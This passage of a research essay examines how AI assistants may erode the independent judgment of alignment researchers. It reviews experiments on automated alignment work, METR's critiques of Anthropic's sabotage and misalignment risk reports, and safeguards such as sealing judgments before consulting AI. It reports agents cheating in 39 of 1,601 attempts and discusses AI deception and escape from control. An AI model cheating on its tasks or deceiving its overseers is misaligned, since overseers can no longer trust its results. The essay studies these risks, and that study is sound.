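The agents converged strongly on one approach for each failure. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet this time, giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. The two results are compatible if variety helps most when nobody knows which approach is best. The April problem was open, but researchers had already published promising methods for most of the August failures, and all the agents had access to the same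 survey of that literature.

The August study also shows how a fixed test can miss a pattern. The system rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had too few questions for the system to reject a method over a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would have fallen only about one time in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme because the tests shared questions and some used the same model, but the decline was probably real, and a person had to look at the ten results together to see it.

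Benchmarks reduce the need for judgment but don't remove it, because people chose the benchmarks and models graded some of them. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but they relied on Opus 4.8 to confirm cheating by agents also running on Opus 4.8, so the figure leaves out any cheating the model would not recognize.

One experiment resembled the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The result is striking, but the audit is a proxy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that success with measurable failures may not extend to research that is hard to check.

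### How independent is the outside check?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared. In 2026 METR examined the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

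Reviewers later that year disagreed with Anthropic in more important ways. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Safeguards might keep the risk low in the next model too, but protection that depends on limited ability could end with a more capable model. They also thought the report's methods were far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence.

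Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. By publishing these disagreements, METR did more than repeat the company's verdict.

Anthropic nevertheless controlled much of what METR could see and publish. The October reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. The reviewers had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review. But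 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its interpretation of evidence that METR itself said often had several plausible readings.

Anthropic had announced closer access for METR on October 15, three weeks before those November publications. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Closer access should help them find evidence that the company's report left out. But if they use Claude to search that evidence, they may miss the same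 things Anthropic's staff do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker reasons to dismiss METR's findings, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points.

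Institutional independence also differs from independent judgment as defined here. A reviewer who is free to say anything but starts from Anthropic's report has already seen another judge's answer. People in this debate also often read one another's work before publication. Greenblatt thanks two of the three October reviewers, along with Jan Leike, a co-author of the April experiment, for comments or discussion. Leike also gave feedback on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and Bowkis gave feedback on the August experiment. These exchanges probably corrected mistakes, and none required AI, but they make agreement among these works weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had never spoken.

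An auditor also needs an accepted standard to audit against. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Until researchers have such methods, METR's verdict is an expert opinion, though it is better informed than most.

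None of this work measures whether an AI assistant changes an alignment researcher's verdict. The closest proposal comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who suggest having non-experts work with an agent on research problems that specialists solved too recently for the model to have learned the solutions in training. Different teams would review the agent's work in different ways, and the experimenters would compare how often each team reached the correct result. If they also included people working without an agent and recorded which problems each person got wrong, they could see whether the assistant makes errors less common, more similar from person to person, or both.

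## Safeguards and how well each is supported

Researchers may be able to keep their judgment independent by changing when and how they use AI assistants. Experimenters have tested several such changes, mostly on volunteers doing short tasks. The best-supported one is for each person to record an answer before seeing the assistant's.

### Answering before the assistant does

A reviewer who writes down her score before she opens the assistant has to look for reasons herself, and has a record of what she thought without it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two similar ones on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30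 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Repeated the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three designs helped people when the AI was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall, so people probably did slightly worse with them when the AI was right. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants also found the designs more complex to use.

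A group could benefit even though its members were no more accurate on average. If two people separately receive the same wrong suggestion, the chance that both repeat it falls from 41 percent (0.64 × 0.64) to 23 percent (0.48 × 0.48).

The benefit of making a judgment before seeing the AI's can disappear once people consult the AI. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read witness testimony and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged it afterward. But after the first group saw the assessment and could revise their answers, only 43 percent (32 of 74) were right. Another 32 chose "medium,"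 and only 10 agreed with the AI. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced much the same pattern.

A team that collects first answers but counts only the revised ones may lose most of the benefit, so it has to keep the first answers and use them in its decision.

Judging first could also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 63 percent of those who saw the AI's assessment first were right on both cases where the AI was right, against 35 percent of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference. A randomized trial with clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, also suggests that any loss of accuracy is small. Clinicians who used AI as a first opinion scored 9.9 points higher on diagnosis than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher.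 The difference between the two AI groups was not significant.

### Starting from a person's plan

When an assistant does most of the writing, the stage at which a person contributes affects how varied the results are. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, produced short stories in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They measured variety as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt.

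| Who did the work | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 |
| AI, with people revising | 0.40 |
| AI, with a person planning | 0.36 |
| AI, with a person writing the draft | 0.28 |
| AI, with people reviewing | 0.21 |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 |

People who only commented on AI drafts added almost no variety, although researchers are likely to keep this role when they delegate the writing. A person's plan added much more, and most of that variety remained after the AI stages that followed. Revision by people added the most, but those stories received the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed arrangements. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, and their review and revision conditions involved people twice per story. Nobody has repeated the test with research assessments. If the result also holds there, our reviewer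 should write her own outline, which would take perhaps half an hour, before she asks for a draft.

When an AI plans a task, asking the user a question about the plan may reduce overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Asking people to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, though participants thought that question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither.

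### Safeguards with mixed results

People who have already learned to do a task alone may still miss an assistant's errors. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), using a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease by judging which of two colors of cell was more common. The AI was right about every kind of sample except one, which it always misclassified.

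In the third experiment, 99 people classified 40 samples unaided and got 7 percent of the misleading ones wrong. With the AI on, their error rate on misleading samples rose to 37 percent. Another 98 people started with the AI and got 37 percent of the misleading samples wrong, then 33 percent without it. Four-fifths of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

So neither practicing without the AI nor knowing that it was fallible protected people. This is compatible with the benefit of judging first, because these participants did not record their own answer to each new sample before seeing the AI's. A researcher who learned to review papers before AI existed may still need to write down her own verdict on each new paper. Errors also persisted after the AI was gone, which is a reason to have some reviewers avoid it for months rather than for one review.

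Warnings had some effect in this task, although they did not reduce the opinion shifts in the autocomplete experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told one group of students that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 percent were correct, and gave a third neither figure. While using the AI, the groups got 13, 20 and 29 percent of the misleading samples wrong, respectively. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people without AI. Warnings may work better here because participants can check the AI's answer by looking at the cells, whereas a writer has no comparable way to check her opinion. An error rate is easy to display once it has been measured, but nobody has measured one for open research questions.

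Expertise protects people only sometimes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly, but only 46 percent when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI strongly influenced inexperienced readers, but very experienced readers called the same number of scans unremarkable with the AI as without it.

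Another option is to use several assistants with different instructions. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write two short essays with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people had both, each model had its own role. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity between people's ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but the difference between one and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

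Both arrangements improved the essays, though people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. The experiment changed the number of models and their roles together, so any benefit could have come from the roles alone. It also measured the similarity of ideas but not of errors, and two assistants that suggest different topics could still overlook the same appendix.

### Tools and rules for a whole field

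A tool that knows what it has suggested to other people could avoid giving everyone the same idea. Xu and colleagues built such a system, called DivAlign, and tested it on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. It generates several research directions for each person, then chooses one by maximizing

fit − λ × similarity to the closest direction already chosen for someone else

where λ sets how much the system penalizes repetition. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a researcher has two candidate directions. One has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to a colleague's direction, so it scores 0.73. The other has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4, so it scores 0.74 and the system chooses it.

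DivAlign lowered the average similarity between researchers' directions from 0.331 to 0.294, compared with a simpler method that asked once for a direction based on a rough profile. The similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbor fell from 0.704 to 0.608. About two-fifths of that second drop came from using more detailed profiles and choosing among several candidates, without any penalty for repetition. A model scored how well the directions fit the researchers, so the test does not show whether researchers would want to pursue them. The system also needs access to everyone's suggestions, which competing laboratories may refuse to share. It can spread people across topics, as Kitcher's chemists needed, but it does not help when four people review the same claim.

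Conferences and journals can instead set rules for reviewers. Some ban AI from reviewing, while others let reviewers use it to polish their own text. Saha and colleagues concluded that rules allowing only polishing cannot currently be enforced, because detectors cannot reliably distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. At ICLR 2026, about 60,000 reviews were not classified as fully AI-generated. If reviewers had written all of these themselves and polished half of them with AI, Pangram's 3.1 percent error rate on polished reviews would have resulted in about 900 being falsely flagged. A complete ban would be easier to enforce, but it would take away language help from reviewers who need it. The NeurIPS trial should give organizers a better basis for choosing a rule.

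Disclosure would help an editor identify reviews that may share a source if reviewers name the tool and say whether they reached a verdict before using it. But few authors declare their AI use, and a label meant to encourage scrutiny may also lead people to make shallower changes to a text. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed keystroke records from 869 sessions in which people edited scientific abstracts. When participants with at least a master's degree knew that AI had written an abstract, the share of their edits that restructured the text was 16 percentage points lower, and the share that replaced wording was 19 points higher.

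The same records show that the amount of editing is a poor measure of independence. People made about 300 edits per abstract on average, yet the differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts remained. An editor trying to judge a reviewer's independence would learn more from knowing whether the reviewer's score or the AI draft came first. Timestamping the score would show this without recording every keystroke, which many writers would reasonably see as surveillance.

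Setting a decision rule before anyone sees the results could also make a verdict harder to slant. When researchers told Claude Code to find support for a hypothesis, its verdicts changed far more than its estimates. A safety team could agree to accept a claim of reduced deception only if deception falls on at least four of five tests, including one with reworded questions. Nobody has tested whether such rules make safety reviewers more accurate. A rule can be wrong, so reviewers should be able to depart from it if they state their reasons.

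### A protocol for reviewing a safety claim

Breast cancer screening already combines several of these safeguards. Two radiologists typically interpret each mammogram independently, and the case goes to arbitration if they disagree (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). Alignment teams could adapt this practice.

Suppose six researchers must judge whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. The developer supplies a report and 2,000 transcripts of test conversations. The team could proceed as follows.

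1. Before seeing the results, the team turns the claim into a question that later events will settle, such as whether an outside group will find the same reduction with reworded questions within six months. It also agrees on a decision rule.
2. A coordinator outside the team draws 150 transcripts at random and gives 25 different ones to each reviewer. Everyone reads these, along with the report and its appendices, without AI summaries.
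3. Each reviewer writes private notes, then sends the coordinator a sealed probability that the claim is true and the main reason for it.
4. Three reviewers, chosen by lot for a six-month term, consult an AI assistant. They ask what the report assumes and which transcripts count against their own verdict. The other three spend the same time rereading without AI.
5. All six submit a second probability. Anyone who has changed her mind records why, and whether she checked the reason in the original material.
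6. A model judge receives the report and transcripts, but not the reviewers' drafts, and lists objections. It comes from a different developer than both the assistant and the model under review.
7. The coordinator reveals all the probabilities and objections at once, and the team meets for the first time. The final record includes the sealed probabilities as well as the team's conclusion.

The second step gives the team a good chance of seeing a fairly common problem. If 2 percent of transcripts show the problem, a reviewer who reads 25 has a 40 percent chance of seeing it, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the six reviewers will. If only one transcript in a thousand shows it, the team's chance falls to 14 percent, so the team also needs the assistant to search the rest.

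People and models may complement each other in detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people often recognized malicious intentions that an AI had missed in examples of deceptive behavior. The AI's flags also led people to look again at behavior they might otherwise have dismissed as harmless.

The experiments on judging first support the sealed probabilities. The case for using another developer's model and keeping some reviewers AI-free is mostly theoretical. The team should give the second model's agreement little weight but check its specific objections. The AI-free reviewers matter because arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not share it, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out about eye disease. Discussion may correct misreadings, as it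 seems to have done in TASTE, but it comes last because it ends the reviewers' independence.

### Measuring the team's own error correlation

Once the outcomes of enough of these questions are known, the team can estimate how strongly its members' errors are correlated. It should use the second probabilities, which reviewers submit after consulting the assistant or rereading but before the discussion. Any probability above 50 percent counts as a yes.

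Suppose 40 questions have been settled, and reviewers in both groups were wrong on 10 of them, an error rate (e) of 0.25. If two reviewers' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 2.5 questions (0.25 × 0.25 × 40). Suppose that two AI-free reviewers were in fact both wrong on 4 questions on average, and two assisted reviewers on 7. If b is the share of questions on which both were wrong, the correlation is

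ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The correlation between two reviewers' errors is (0.100 − 0.0625)/0.1875, or 0.2, for the AI-free reviewers and (0.175 − 0.0625)/0.1875, or 0.6, for the assisted reviewers. The three AI-free reviewers therefore provide the equivalent of 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent judgments, and the three assisted reviewers provide 3/2.2, or about 1.4. The assistant left each person's accuracy unchanged but reduced the group's independent information by about a third.

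Some of the correlation in both groups comes from hard questions that mislead everyone. Because both groups answer the same questions, the difference between their correlations measures the assistant's effect better than either correlation alone.

Forty questions are too few for a firm answer. The estimated correlation for a single pair of reviewers could easily be off by 0.3, and getting within 0.1 would take about 400 questions. Several teams could pool their records, or a coordinator could plant known errors in practice material instead of waiting for events. If the assistant also changed the reviewers' accuracy, the team should compare the errors of each group's average probability, since a more accurate assistant could make up for the added correlation.

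The record of changes shows whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose that assisted reviewers switched to the assistant's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 11 of the 20 where it was wrong and they were right. They would be following it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the time they spend deciding whether to trust it would gain them almost nothing.

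### A randomized trial

A trial could test the protocol sooner than real events would. The organizers would prepare sets of evidence about AI safety claims, each with one serious flaw that they had planted or that specialists had found too recently to be in the models' training data. They would randomly assign researchers to work without AI, to use an assistant from the start, or to seal a judgment before using one. Everyone would have the same amount of time. The main outcome would be how often all four members of a panel missed the flaw.

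If 120 researchers, 40 in each group, each reviewed 12 sets of evidence, each group would complete 120 panel reviews. If panels missed 30 percent of flaws when they used the assistant from the start and 15 percent when they judged first, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 80 percent would actually take a somewhat larger trial, because the same people would serve on several panels. Alignment research is a small field, so even 120 researchers would be hard to recruit, and the organizers might have to include researchers from neighboring fields.

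Each researcher should stay in one group, since people who have used an AI can repeat its errors when they later work without it. The organizers should also compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they actually did. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, for example, radiologists could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer, and some used it for scans the AI had marked as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Comparing the two sets of readings directly would have been misleading, because the choice of software depended partly on the AI's results.

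### Lost speed, language, compliance and better judges

The protocol's most obvious drawback is that it is slow. If the reading and notes take each reviewer three hours, a claim takes 18 hours of skilled time before anyone opens an assistant. That is reasonable for a decision about releasing a powerful model, but not for every internal memo. Most of the burden falls on the reviewers, especially those working without AI, who may appear less productive than their colleagues. An employer that wants independent reviews would have to count the reading as part of the job.

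Researchers who write in a second language could lose more. AI help appears to have raised their output more than other people's. A ban could drive some of them out of reviewing, and the field would also lose their different training. The protocol does not require one. A reviewer could write her notes in any language, seal her probability, and then use AI to translate or edit her text. An AI-free reviewer could do the same after submitting her second probability. Because even light edits can remove a "perhaps" or reverse a comparison, she should check the edited version against her notes. Her sealed probability would also be a record of her doubts if the final text sounded too confident.

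Some people will use AI even when asked not to, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. Da Silva and colleagues discarded 22 of 891 editing sessions because they appeared to involve AI. A sealed probability does not prove that a reviewer worked alone, since she could have copied it from an assistant. Teams can reduce the temptation by setting realistic deadlines and by not penalizing people who admit to using a tool, because it is more useful to know that AI was used than to believe wrongly that the work was independent.

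The strongest objection to a rule that encourages researchers to defend their first answers is that the assistant's answers may be better. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. If researchers do the same, the rule could make their decisions worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, though this was an exploratory analysis of 27 participants.

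Reviewers who seal their answers before seeing the assistant's do not have to defend them later, and their independent answers are useful even when the assistant is better than every reviewer. Suppose that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time and three reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. A majority of the reviewers is right 78 percent of the time, slightly less often than the assistant. If the team follows the assistant unless all three reviewers independently reached the opposite answer, it is right 85 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.343). If the reviewers had seen the assistant's answer first and adopted it, the team would have been right only 80 percent of the time.
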